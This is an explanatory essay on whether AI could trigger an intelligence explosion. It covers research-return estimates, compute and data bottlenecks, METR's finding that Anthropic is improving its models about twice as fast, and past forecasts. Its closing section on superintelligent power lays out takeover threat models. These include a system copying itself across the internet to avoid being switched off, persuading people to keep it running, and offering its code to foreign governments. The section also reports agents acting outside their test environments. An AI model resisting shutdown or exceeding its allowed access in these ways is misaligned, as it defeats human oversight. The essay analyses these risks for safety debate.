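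Thorstad's most important argument is that good ideas become harder to find. US regulators approved more than forty new drugs per billion dollars of research in the 1950s, but fewer than one by the 2000s, adjusted for inflation. Rich countries increased their spending on agricultural research by over 60% between 1971 and 1991, yet growth in crop yields fell by 15%. He expects automated researchers to run into the same difficulty, because it comes from the problem itself, regardless of who is working on it.

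He is probably right about that, but it doesn't show that progress would slow down, because β already represents the growing difficulty. The outcome depends on whether the workforce grows faster than the difficulty. Thorstad's own example is Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. Between 1971 and 2014 the productivity of chip research fell eighteenfold, so keeping up the pace took about eighteen times as much research, or a little over four doublings of effort. The number of transistors doubled about 21 times over the same period, which puts r at around 5 even though ideas had become far harder to find. Falling research productivity is therefore compatible with an r well above 1, although the effort here included equipment as well as people, and Chan and colleagues point out that r is lower when only labour grows.

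Thorstad's objection to extrapolation is harder to answer. Chalmers supported his proportionality thesis by comparing the computing pioneer Alan Turing with an average person. A fairly small advantage in ability let Turing design a computer, while the average person would design nothing important. Thorstad replies that this single case comes from the very beginning of computing, when the easy ideas were still available, and is no evidence about the hundredth round of self-improvement. Ho and Whitfill have a similar worry about their own estimates. Jones wrote his equation for economies where the number of researchers grows by a few per cent a year, but in an intelligence explosion it would grow by orders of magnitude within a few years. Chan and colleagues accept that r must eventually fall below 1 as AI approaches physical and computational limits, but they don't know how much progress is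 possible before then.

Thorstad also argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than the resources behind it. The number of transistors on the best chips rose about 33 million-fold in fifty years, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. In chess, Go, weather prediction and protein folding, exponential growth in computing power has produced only linear gains in performance. Part of this evidence depends on the choice of scale. Players of chess and Go usually measure strength with Elo ratings, and Ord points out that an Elo rating is the logarithm of a more basic measure, the odds of winning. A program whose rating rises steadily is improving exponentially by that measure. There may be no single right scale for intelligence, which is a reason for both sides to be more careful about calling its growth linear or exponential.

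Kirk-Giannini and Davidson (2025), in *Rebooting the singularity*, reply to Thorstad partly by separating a strong version of the hypothesis from a weaker one, which they argue is much easier to defend and nearly as worrying for AI safety. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?*, an abstract on the same debate, similarly holds that the most extreme take-offs are highly improbable but that a short burst of self-improvement that matters for safety is credible. This seems right. Thorstad has a strong case against anyone who is confident that machines will soon be as far above us as we are above mice. But people could lose control of events much earlier, and his arguments apply less to that possibility.

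### Computing power for experiments

AI researchers test their ideas by training models, which takes a lot of computing power. If a company automated its research and had a thousand times as many researchers, they would all have to share the same computers. Whether this would stop an intelligence explosion depends on how far clever researchers can make up for a shortage of experiments.

Economists describe this with a number called ρ (rho). At ρ = 1, researchers can fully replace computing power. At ρ = 0 they can replace it only in part, so extra researchers always help but progress is slower than if both had grown. Below 0, the scarce resource eventually sets a ceiling. If the two count equally, the formula is

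research effort = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

where *K* is computing power for experiments and *L* is research labour. Let both start at 1, set ρ to −0.2 and make *L* infinite. The second term disappears, and effort rises from 1 to 2⁵, or 32. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* gives about 30 for the same value of ρ. So even an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers could not speed up software progress more than about thirtyfold on this assumption. Such a ceiling would rule out a mathematical singularity, but not an intelligence explosion. At thirty times the present pace, a decade of progress takes four months.

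The case of ρ = 0 has no ceiling, but it may be worse for the loop. Ho and Whitfill estimate the importance of computing power from its share of research spending. In 2024 OpenAI spent about $1 billion on computing for research and $700 million on salaries, and after some adjustments Ho and Whitfill put computing's share at two-thirds. Improving software alone then increases only the remaining third of research effort, so they cut every estimate of r to a third of its value. The range of 1.2 to 1.9 becomes roughly 0.4 to 0.6, and progress would fade instead of accelerating. Inferring importance from spending assumes a competitive market, which is doubtful for a company growing as fast as OpenAI.

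Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, reply that better algorithms have also made experiments more efficient, so the same computers could run more and more of them. This works only if the experiments can stay the same size. A company that becomes twice as efficient may use the gain to train a model that is effectively twice as large. If experiments have to grow with the largest models to be informative, the company can't run any more of them than before. A 2025 analysis by Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu reached different results depending on this assumption. If small experiments were enough, researchers and computing power could replace each other. If experiments had to approach the scale of the largest models, the two were strong complements. In that case, Chan and colleagues conclude, software alone could not produce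 an intelligence explosion.

The evidence is mixed on whether small experiments can show what will work at large scale. Developers can already predict some properties of large models from very small ones. But the transformer, the design behind today's language models, brings large gains when computing power is high and fairly small gains when it is low, so a company that had tested it only at small scale might have dropped it. Ho and Whitfill would like to see controlled experiments, such as randomly assigning computing budgets to researchers and measuring what each group discovers. A direct test at the largest scale would need as much computing power as a leading training run, so very few organisations could carry it out.

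### Training data

AI models have learned mostly from text that people wrote. Chan and colleagues report that internet data is on course to grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress after 2028. People may also struggle to write useful examples for systems that outperform them.

In mathematics and programming, developers have got around the shortage by letting a model attempt many problems, checking its answers automatically and training it on what worked. AI research suits this method fairly well, because an AI agent can change a training program, run it and measure whether the resulting model is better. In biology, by contrast, checking an answer may require an experiment that takes months and gives a noisy result.

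Ord suspects that, even with unlimited computing power, progress could level off in fields where nobody has a clean way to score the answers. A shortage of data might therefore change what an intelligence explosion produces without preventing it. AI systems could become extraordinarily good at AI research but no better than people at, for example, judging policy, and still be dangerous.

If most past software progress came from better data, Ho and Whitfill would think a software explosion less likely, since clever algorithms would have contributed less than people assume. But AI systems can improve data too, by filtering it or inventing more varied problems.

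### Tasks that resist automation

A few slow steps can hold back an otherwise fast process. Suppose a research project takes 100 days, and AI can speed up 90 days of the work but not the other 10. Even if AI did those 90 days of work instantly, the project would still take 10 days, so AI could make it at most ten times faster. Thorstad makes this point about the parts of an algorithm, drawing on work by the economist Philippe Aghion and colleagues.

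Duraisamy (2025), in *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, applies the general formula, known to computer engineers as Amdahl's law, to science:

speed-up = 1 / (1 − f + f/S)

Here *f* is the share of the work that AI can accelerate, and *S* is how many times faster that share becomes. With *f* = 0.9 and *S* = 100, the whole project goes about 9.2 times as fast. Raising *S* from 100 to 1,000 increases that only to 9.9 times. Raising *f* to 0.99 increases the maximum possible speedup from 10 times to 100. So once AI is very fast at most of the work, making it faster still helps much less than automating the next task.

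The formula is sound, but the share is not fixed. AI companies have a strong incentive to automate whatever slows them down, and they may find ways to do without a slow step altogether. Chan and colleagues cite a mathematical model in which fast enough automation of both software and hardware research could set off an explosion despite such bottlenecks, but they admit that nobody has data on which research tasks will stay hard to automate. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, the economist Benjamin Jones similarly models the effect of AI on any field as depending on the share of tasks AI performs, how productive it is at them and how strong the bottlenecks are.

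Cunningham (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, gives a different reason to expect less than an explosion while people still do part of the research. Each new generation of AI agents makes some improvements on its own, like a picker taking the apples within reach, but soon runs into diminishing returns. The company then benefits more from investing in human researchers again. Progress would jump with each new generation, but its rate would not rise permanently. The argument depends on people being able to make some improvements that the agents can't, so it would be much weaker once AI could do everything that human researchers do.

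Even with full automation, there would be limits on how much research could be done in parallel. Under the growth equation, a company that suddenly had a vast number of researchers would make a vast amount of progress almost at once. Ho and Whitfill find this implausible, because researchers have to wait for experiments to finish and some discoveries depend on earlier ones. In Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, the economist Phil Trammell argues that the standard model lacks a parameter for how much research can usefully be done at the same time. In his version, the current quality of the software limits how much a larger workforce can achieve. This would slow an explosion, but the new parameter is hard to estimate.

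The equation also counts every copy of an AI researcher as one more researcher. A commenter on *Rebooting the singularity* objected that human researchers each bring their own ideas and training, whereas copies of one model are identical. One of the paper's two co-authors answered with an imaginary researcher called Ava. Copies of Ava would start out identical but could retrain and specialise, while a company hiring ordinary engineers would have to accept weaker and weaker candidates as it grew. The commenter agreed that the first few copies would raise output roughly in proportion, but expected each further copy to add less, because a company staffed entirely by Avas would share her blind spots and become a "groupthink factory". Nobody has tested this with systems at the level of expert researchers, and counting each copy as a full researcher may well be the weakest assumption in the estimates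 of a workforce of millions.

### Long training runs

Training a leading model can take three months or more. If every improvement required training a new one, a company could complete the loop only about four times a year, however many researchers it had.

Developers can reduce the delay by improving an existing model repeatedly after its main training, or by using more efficient training methods to reach a given level of ability sooner. Eth and Davidson suggest that training runs could keep getting shorter in this way, so that progress continued to accelerate. Chan and colleagues have no direct evidence of how far this could go. A company can also use a more efficient method to train a more capable model in the same three months instead of finishing sooner, and competition has often favoured the more capable model.

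### Why an intelligence explosion needs no singularity

Ord calls the time for one trip around the loop the generation time, and shows that whether a true mathematical singularity is possible depends on it. The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff gave a clear example in 1985. Suppose that AI systems do all the work of making computers faster, and that the first doubling of speed takes them two years. The AI systems then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, then three, and so on. These times add up to four years, so computing speed would double infinitely many times and pass every finite level before the end of the fourth year.

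The example works only because the generation time shrinks towards zero. Each round adds a finite amount, so a finite number of rounds can add only a finite total, however large the gains become. According to Ord's theorem, a loop that runs in separate rounds has a singularity exactly when it meets two conditions. The Zeno condition, named after the Greek philosopher known for paradoxes about endless steps, requires the generation times to shrink quickly enough for infinitely many rounds to fit into a finite period. The boundlessness condition requires the total gains from all the rounds to exceed every limit.

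A singularity requires the rounds of improvement to get shorter quickly enough that their total time is finite, which is the Zeno condition. If the rounds take one year, half a year, a third of a year, a quarter and so on, their lengths approach zero, but their sum grows without limit and there is never a singularity. In Solomonoff's example each round takes half as long as the last, which is easily fast enough. The size of the gains matters surprisingly little, since adding the same fixed amount every round is enough if the Zeno condition holds.

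In practice, the generation time almost certainly has a minimum. Ord's examples range from decades, for a successor to the machines that print today's most advanced chips, to seconds, for changes to the software tools around a model. The shortest loops improve only a small part of the system and soon run out of useful changes if the model stays the same. Solomonoff's example would be limited by the time it takes to build new chips, and chip research has also needed more and more labour to keep up its pace.

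A minimum generation time rules out a singularity but still allows enormous growth. Suppose each round takes three months and increases capability by the square of its current level. Starting at 1, capability goes to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then about 3.3 million within fifteen months. It never becomes infinite, but it outgrows any exponential curve. In the continuous equation with a fixed power of *A*, any growth faster than exponential leads to a singularity. But once Ord includes the length of each round, fast growth without a singularity becomes the normal case. Even Ray Kurzweil, who did much to popularise the word, thought a mathematical singularity unlikely because he could not see how a finite world could produce infinite knowledge.

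Ord describes a plausible course for an intelligence explosion in four phases. At first, progress is exponential at the speed of human research. As AI takes over more of the work, the generation time falls and the growth rate climbs. When the generation time can't fall any further, growth becomes exponential again, but at a much higher rate. Eventually it levels off as the systems approach some limit. That limit could be the best possible use of silicon chips or of neural networks, or a lack of training data, so the explosion might stop well short of the most intelligent system that physics allows, though it could still stop far above human level.

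People could have trouble keeping up during any of these phases, even without a singularity. Ord notes that if AI made research ten times faster and changed nothing else about the curve, each year would bring a decade of progress. A four-year election cycle would then include as much progress as forty years did at the old pace.

It would also be hard to tell which course progress was on. If a measure of AI capability grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, growth would be faster than exponential but could continue forever without reaching infinity. Low returns now do not rule out an explosion either, since later rounds might bring higher ones. Ord regards returns above 1 over some range as limited evidence for an explosion, and suggests that governments might require leading AI companies to report their generation times.

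## Is AI already speeding up its own development?

AI is already speeding up AI research at the leading companies. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic in 2026. It concluded that the company was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. It is much less clear whether this speed-up will lead to further speed-ups.

AI assistance, acceleration and a self-sustaining loop are easy to confuse. Assistance means that people finish particular tasks sooner. Acceleration means that AI itself improves faster as a result. Assistance doesn't automatically lead to acceleration, because researchers may spend the time they save waiting for experiments. In a self-sustaining loop, progress would keep accelerating even if a company hired nobody and bought no more computers. This requires returns to research effort (r) above 1. A company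 can have a great deal of assistance, and some acceleration, without such a loop.

### AI's share of the work

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* has the most detailed figures on AI assistance. In May 2026, Claude, the company's family of models, wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its codebase, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. The typical engineer added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024.

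Anthropic warns that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures quantity, not quality. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, has tried to work out what the figure implies for research, using assumptions that some colleagues reject. A commenter on his analysis applied Amdahl's law. If engineers used to spend half their time on work other than coding, and each piece of code still needs as much of that other work, even instant coding could only double their output. So an eightfold increase means engineers now spend much less time on the other work for each piece of code, either because AI has taken over some of the planning and checking or because much of the extra code matters less.

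In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 employees from its research teams. The median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with the model Mythos Preview as without any AI. Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower, partly because METR had found that software developers can overestimate how much AI helps them.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* later proposed a more direct measure, the share of the company's research and development that AI performs itself. By August 2026, Claude led 26% of that work, up from 1% in March, with people supervising only at a high level. Engadget reported the 26% figure in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026). The rise is steep, but 26% is still a limited share. If Claude did its part instantly and had no effect on the rest, research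 and development overall would go only about 1.35 times as fast. Any larger speed-up would have to come mostly from people working faster with AI's help.

Claude does best when someone has set the goal in advance. Anthropic asks each new model to speed up code that trains a small AI model as much as possible. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average. In April 2026, Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast, whereas a skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. The possible gain depends heavily on how inefficient the code was to begin with, so this result does not mean that real training runs could be made 52 times as fast. The test is more useful for comparing models.

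In another experiment, Claude agents worked on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one, an open problem in AI safety. The goal was to close the gap between the weak model's own performance and that of the strong model when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in roughly a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing power. They designed every experiment themselves, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The result did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

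According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), by September the company had met its goal of building an automated "research intern", which it defines as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. OpenAI's staff still set the research priorities and decide which results to pursue, and the company expects a smaller speedup in overall progress than in its figures for code and experiments.

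### What people still do better

AI is weaker at deciding what to do next. Anthropic tested this on 129 moments from real research sessions, deliberately chosen because the researcher had taken a detour and could have done better. It showed Claude models the work up to that point and asked for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session turned out, judged whether the model or the researcher had the better idea. The best model won 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. But on 127 other moments, when the researcher had made a strong choice, the models won only about 20% of the time.

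Anthropic believes people are still better than AI at research taste and judgement, which include picking the problems worth working on, telling reliable results from unreliable ones and knowing when to abandon an approach. The company calls it "genuinely unclear" whether today's training methods and model designs could produce these skills. Without them, Claude could assist researchers but could not drive AI progress on its own.

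AI could still speed up research a good deal without good research taste. Ideas as important as the transformer arrive years apart, and Anthropic argues that most progress in between is incremental. Researchers scale something up, see what breaks, fix it and try again, and Claude is already good at that kind of work. People would then spend most of their time choosing research directions, and each would guide far more work than before.

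People's attention is becoming a limit too. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, found that by August interactive AI agents were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. Even non-technical staff would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced. Anthropic already uses Claude to both write and review code. In a retrospective test, the automated reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on the company's website. Automated review helps, but it also means that people check less of the work themselves.

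### METR's assessment of Anthropic

None of these figures can show whether AI as a whole is improving faster. METR tried to measure that, as Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes. METR staff equivalent to about two and a half full-time people worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, although Anthropic let METR use its models for free. The data included scores for unreleased models, but METR had no unrestricted access to those models or to Anthropic's internal systems, as Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*.

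METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, bases its main measurement on AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The index combines results from many benchmarks into a single scale, so models tested on different benchmarks can be compared. METR estimated that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). By that estimate, Anthropic made roughly two years of progress, at the old pace, in one year. Other choices in the analysis gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

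METR judged overall that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4 times. METR suggested that the estimates might differ because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. The lower figure is a good reason not to assume that the whole industry has doubled its pace.

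The index also has weaknesses. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, notes on how Anthropic used the index for Mythos Preview, describes several of them. Most benchmarks are too easy for the best models, which makes those models' scores less certain, and the result depends on which benchmarks the index includes. Few tests and models appear in both the internal and the public data, so the two are hard to put on one scale.

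The acceleration is hard to see from public models alone. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone could look at them and see a single jump at Mythos Preview and otherwise no change in pace. The scores of Anthropic's unreleased models rule out that interpretation.

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's report, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, explaining that it could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its highest-level conclusions about risk and disclose where they depended on redacted material. It reported that much of that material had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure what to make of it. The estimate is therefore an informed judgement by people with unusual access, and outsiders can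 check only part of it.

### Is AI the cause?

METR guessed AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, but called this estimate substantially uncertain. It was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. It also thought other factors had played a large part in late 2025, when the acceleration began.

Progress has jumped like this before without much help from AI. Epoch AI found that the best scores on its index began to rise about 90% faster in April 2024, around the time companies turned to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. AI was writing very little of Anthropic's code then. A good human idea can therefore nearly double the speed of progress. The 2024 speedup also means that METR compared the past year with a period that was already fast by earlier standards.

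When Anthropic first noticed its index rising faster, it attributed the change to human research. It estimated that the productivity boost its researchers got from AI would have to grow roughly tenfold for overall progress to double. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* takes this to mean about a fortyfold speed-up of research labour, and argues that about fivefold would be enough to double progress.

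Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, later estimated about tenfold. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) works backwards from the doubling. AI improves partly through larger training runs and partly through better software. If each supplies half of the progress and training runs keep growing at the usual rate, software has to improve three times as fast for the total to double. If software supplies two-thirds of the progress, it has to improve 2.5 times as fast.

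Software research depends on experiments as well as labour, so speeding it up takes a disproportionate increase in labour. If labour and computing power matter equally and only labour increases, the pace of research rises with the square root of labour, so tripling the pace takes nine times the labour. Faster progress also uses up the easier ideas sooner, so even more labour is needed. If researchers became ten times as productive, each would do ten days' work in a day, which would achieve far more than hiring ten times as many people.

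Cotra calls the result very uncertain. It roughly matches informal reports from Anthropic's staff, who put their own speed-up at about twelvefold, but people are poor judges of this. If the estimate is right, a tenfold increase in labour has only doubled the overall pace, so the low progress figure is compatible with the high productivity figures. The shortage of computing power for experiments would already be greatly limiting how much AI's help speeds up progress.

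### Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its main set of safety rules, includes a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". Under the July 2026 version, Anthropic meets the threshold if it observes or expects improvement in its models at twice the fastest pace they sustained before AI contributed much. AI must also be a plausible cause of the speedup.

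Anthropic's public position changed quickly during the year. In February it argued that the risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. METR (2026) agreed in May, but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate. The company had relied on a small staff survey and counted one missing answer as a negative one. It had also overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it. METR found something much like this at the company six months later.

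In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, describes a less definite private version of the same report, in which the central estimate was just below two and Anthropic thought it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold.

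Anthropic wrote at the start of November, in a filing for its planned share sale, that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra concludes from METR's findings that the company had probably met it already. Anthropic could meet the threshold before AI had doubled its pace, because the policy counts expected speedups as well as observed ones.

### What AI researchers thought in 2025

Researchers disagreed about an intelligence explosion before most of this evidence existed. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) is based on 40- to 60-minute interviews with 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Eleven were current or former scientists at leading AI companies and nine were academics. The others worked elsewhere in industry or at nonprofits.

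Twenty of the 25 researchers named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Seventeen described much the same path, in which AI first becomes very good at programming and then gradually takes over research. They disagreed about what would happen after that, with researchers at the leading companies taking explosive growth more seriously than academics did.

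The sample was far from random, so 20 out of 25 probably overstates the concern among AI researchers generally. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and many of those who accepted had published on self-improving AI or attended workshops about it. Ten came through personal contacts or other participants' recommendations. The division between companies and universities is also hard to interpret, because company researchers had seen more of the unreleased work but also had more reason to believe it was important.

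Of the 20 participants who gave a clear answer, half expected companies to keep a model in-house if it could do AI research. The most common reason was that releasing the model would also speed up rivals' research. Ten participants mentioned limited computing power, which a company could use either to serve customers or to run its own automated researchers.

### How past forecasts have done

Early forecasters of superintelligence had little data, and Good was wrong by decades. The dates below come from Good's 1965 essay, Vinge's 1993 paper, Kurzweil's 2005 book and *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025.

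| Forecast | What it predicted | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Good, 1965 | An ultraintelligent machine before 2000, more likely than not | Wrong |
| Vinge, 1993 | The means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years; a surprise if it came before 2005 or after 2030 | The thirty years ended in 2023; the wider range is still open |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | Human-level AI by 2029 and the singularity in 2045 | Not yet due |
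| *AI 2027*, 2025 | AI triples the pace of algorithmic progress in early 2027; superintelligence by the end of that year | Slightly ahead of schedule on the pace of research; superintelligence not yet due |

METR's twofold speed-up covers all AI progress, while the threefold speed-up in *AI 2027* covers only algorithms. But Cotra calculates that a twofold overall speed-up requires software to improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast, which is close to the scenario's figure. Mowshowitz puts the current pace several months ahead of the scenario. For the scenario to come true, though, AI would still have to take over all AI research and then improve far beyond human level, both within about a year.

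Several recent forecasts have been too cautious. In January 2026, Cotra's median forecast was that by the end of the year the best model would succeed about half the time on software tasks that take a human expert 24 hours. The best result at that point was about five hours. The next month Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours, and Cotra (2026) wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that her forecast already felt much too conservative. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 during 2026.

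Other forecasts may prove too bold. Anthropic predicted that "powerful AI" would arrive by early 2027, but Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* put the chance of that at about 6%. One reason for doubt is Anthropic's own finding that Claude still has large gaps in choosing goals. AI has recently improved faster than expected at programming and other tasks with clear answers, but this is weaker evidence about its research judgement.

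### What would show that an explosion had begun

Each AI model helps to build the next, but people still direct the work. A sceptic's claim from December 2025, that no AI system had shown sustained self-improvement, therefore remains literally true, but it no longer supports the conclusion that AI contributes little to its own development. According to Globaia's summary of METR's findings, the speed-up came mainly from AI helping researchers. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training by itself, although researchers described "signs of life".

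A doubling of the pace of research is not enough to show a self-sustaining loop, because the speedup could stop there. Ideas get harder to find, so AI would have to help more each year just to maintain the new pace. Cotra nevertheless warns that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted its analysis of bottlenecks.

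The clearest sign of an explosion would be a pace of progress that kept rising while the company's staff and computing power grew no faster than before. A gain on the index that once took a year now takes about six months. If it took only three months by late 2027, mainly because of AI, that would be strong evidence that an explosion was under way. If the pace stayed near double the old one or fell back over the next few generations of models, the feedback loop would look much weaker.

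A company could also test whether progress depends on human direction by giving AI systems full charge of one part of its research for several months, with a fixed computing budget, and comparing the results with those of human-led teams. If the AI-led research kept speeding up, AI assistance to human researchers could not explain the acceleration.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the skills most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure. METR's 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours because its tests contained few tasks that long. Benchmark scores also lag, because a model's score reflects the research that went into building it and doesn't directly measure how much the model will speed up the next round. Half of the researchers who gave Field and colleagues a clear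 answer expected companies to keep their best models for internal use. If companies do, outsiders might not learn of an intelligence explosion until months after it began.

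## Why would greater intelligence give a machine power over people?

A system that can out-think everyone still has to act on the world before it can control anyone. Many people treat that step as obvious. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which maps the arguments speakers make in debates about AI risk, describes a common argument that a vastly more intelligent being can model, predict and exploit less intelligent ones, so people could not control it, negotiate with it or resist it. That may be true, but the argument leaves out how a machine that can predict people would overrule them.

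Whether greater intelligence would give a machine power depends partly on what "intelligence" means. Some people define it as the ability to achieve one's goals across many domains. Patel (2026) objects in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power* that this definition would make Stalin the most intelligent person who ever lived. It also makes a superintelligence powerful by definition, so it can't explain where the power comes from. If intelligence means skill at reasoning and research, which is closer to what AI companies measure, the link to power needs an argument.

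### The comparison with animals

The usual argument is that people control the fate of other species because they are more intelligent. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, suggest that a superintelligence might be as far ahead of us as we are of frogs or fieldmice. They liken people hoping to control a superintelligence that is determined to resist to gorillas hoping to control humans. Gorillas are far stronger than people, but their survival now depends largely on what people decide about forests and hunting.

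Tivy (2023), in *Artificial General Intelligence Is Possible and Deadly*, attributes humans' advantage over other animals to the generality of human intelligence. Beavers and ants are good at a few things, and crows can invent some new techniques, but people have mastered everything from metallurgy to military strategy. Tivy calls the human niche "organized general intelligence" and expects anything better at it to replace us.

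Human power depends on organization as well as intelligence, since a lone person without tools is no match for a gorilla. People had brains much like ours for well over a hundred thousand years before anyone farmed, and for most of that time they were few and not especially powerful. Their power grew as their numbers increased and each generation added to the knowledge and tools it inherited. Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, gives the example of Archimedes, who was probably as gifted as Einstein but could not have discovered relativity. He had no algebraic notation, no calculus and none of the measurements of light that later physicists relied on.

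The history of our species suggests that an isolated genius is weak, but this undermines the comparison with animals less than it might seem to, because a superintelligence need not be isolated. It would start with most of what people have written down, so it would not have to spend thousands of years building up a culture. Its owner could also make many copies of it.

A more serious difference is that people design AI, whereas no other animal designed us. People choose what an AI system learns and test it for dangerous behaviour, which gorillas could not do with early humans. A new system also has no property or legal rights, and it runs on electricity and chips that people supply. These are large advantages, but they help only if people notice a problem and act in time. Rendall and colleagues call it a fallacy to think we could simply switch off a superintelligence, since one with a reason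 to stay on could copy itself across the internet or persuade people to leave it running.

### From thinking to acting

Speed is the easiest advantage to calculate. A system that works at 100 times human pace would do nearly two years of round-the-clock work in one week, or about nine years of work at ordinary office hours. If ministers took three days to meet and agree on a response, the system would have had the equivalent of most of a year to prepare for it. Ten thousand copies working in parallel would do about 19,000 years of round-the-clock work in that week, although many would probably duplicate one another's efforts.

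Software can already reach much of what people value. Genewein and colleagues mention an OpenAI project in which AI found, confirmed and drafted repairs for nearly a thousand flaws in the core of Linux, the operating system that runs much of the internet. Flaws of this kind let someone with limited access to a computer gain more. A system that can find them can help protect computers or break into them. Chan and colleagues report that AI agents have already acted outside their intended test environments.

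A system could earn money by selling software or advice, and use it to hire people for physical work. Many contractors already work for clients they have never met. It could also recruit people by persuasion. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Kobi Hackenburg and others, which found that AI systems are more persuasive than expert humans. They also quote Lukas Gloor's suggestion that a system might send copies of its code to foreign governments, with instructions and a promise of world domination. Those governments would then have their own reasons to keep it running.

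Eventually the system might need fewer human helpers. Tivy describes AI-controlled robots that run mines and factories and make their own replacement parts, and expects people to help build such an industry because it would be profitable. Chan and colleagues say an intelligence explosion might bring forward large-scale atom-by-atom manufacturing by years or decades. These possibilities are much more speculative than software skills, and any power they gave the system would come later.

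Intelligence alone would not give a machine power over people. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that the danger from an autonomous system also depends on its access to the outside world, its ability to keep operating and the weakness of the safeguards around it. A highly intelligent system that can only answer questions on an isolated computer has very little power. But it is also less useful, so companies have a strong incentive to give it access to files, money and other software.

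### Decisive strategic advantage

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom calls the extreme case a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead in technology and other resources large enough to allow "complete world domination". The United States may have come close between 1945 and 1949, when it alone had atomic bombs. It had only a few at first and did not try to conquer the Soviet Union, so nobody knows whether its lead was decisive.

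*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, who wrote that a country with the only superintelligence might be as overwhelming as the conquistadors were to the Aztecs. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico with a few hundred soldiers, but he gained tens of thousands of local allies, and smallpox killed a large part of the population. The conquest shows that a small force can bring down an empire, though better weapons were only part of the reason. A machine with few resources of its own might likewise depend on finding human allies.

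Rapid progress could make a small lead decisive. Suppose some measure of AI capability doubles every year and one country is six months ahead of its rival. The leader is then about 1.4 times as capable. If progress becomes ten times faster in both countries, a six-month lead amounts to five doublings, and the leader is 32 times as capable. According to *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, beyond a certain point the leader could also maintain its advantage indefinitely or even increase it.

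The calculation assumes that the follower stays six months behind. If it could copy or steal each advance within a month, the leader would be only about 1.8 times as capable, even at the faster pace. The leader's advantage therefore depends heavily on how well companies keep their secrets. Some analysts cited by Rendall and colleagues think espionage would make any such advantage short-lived.

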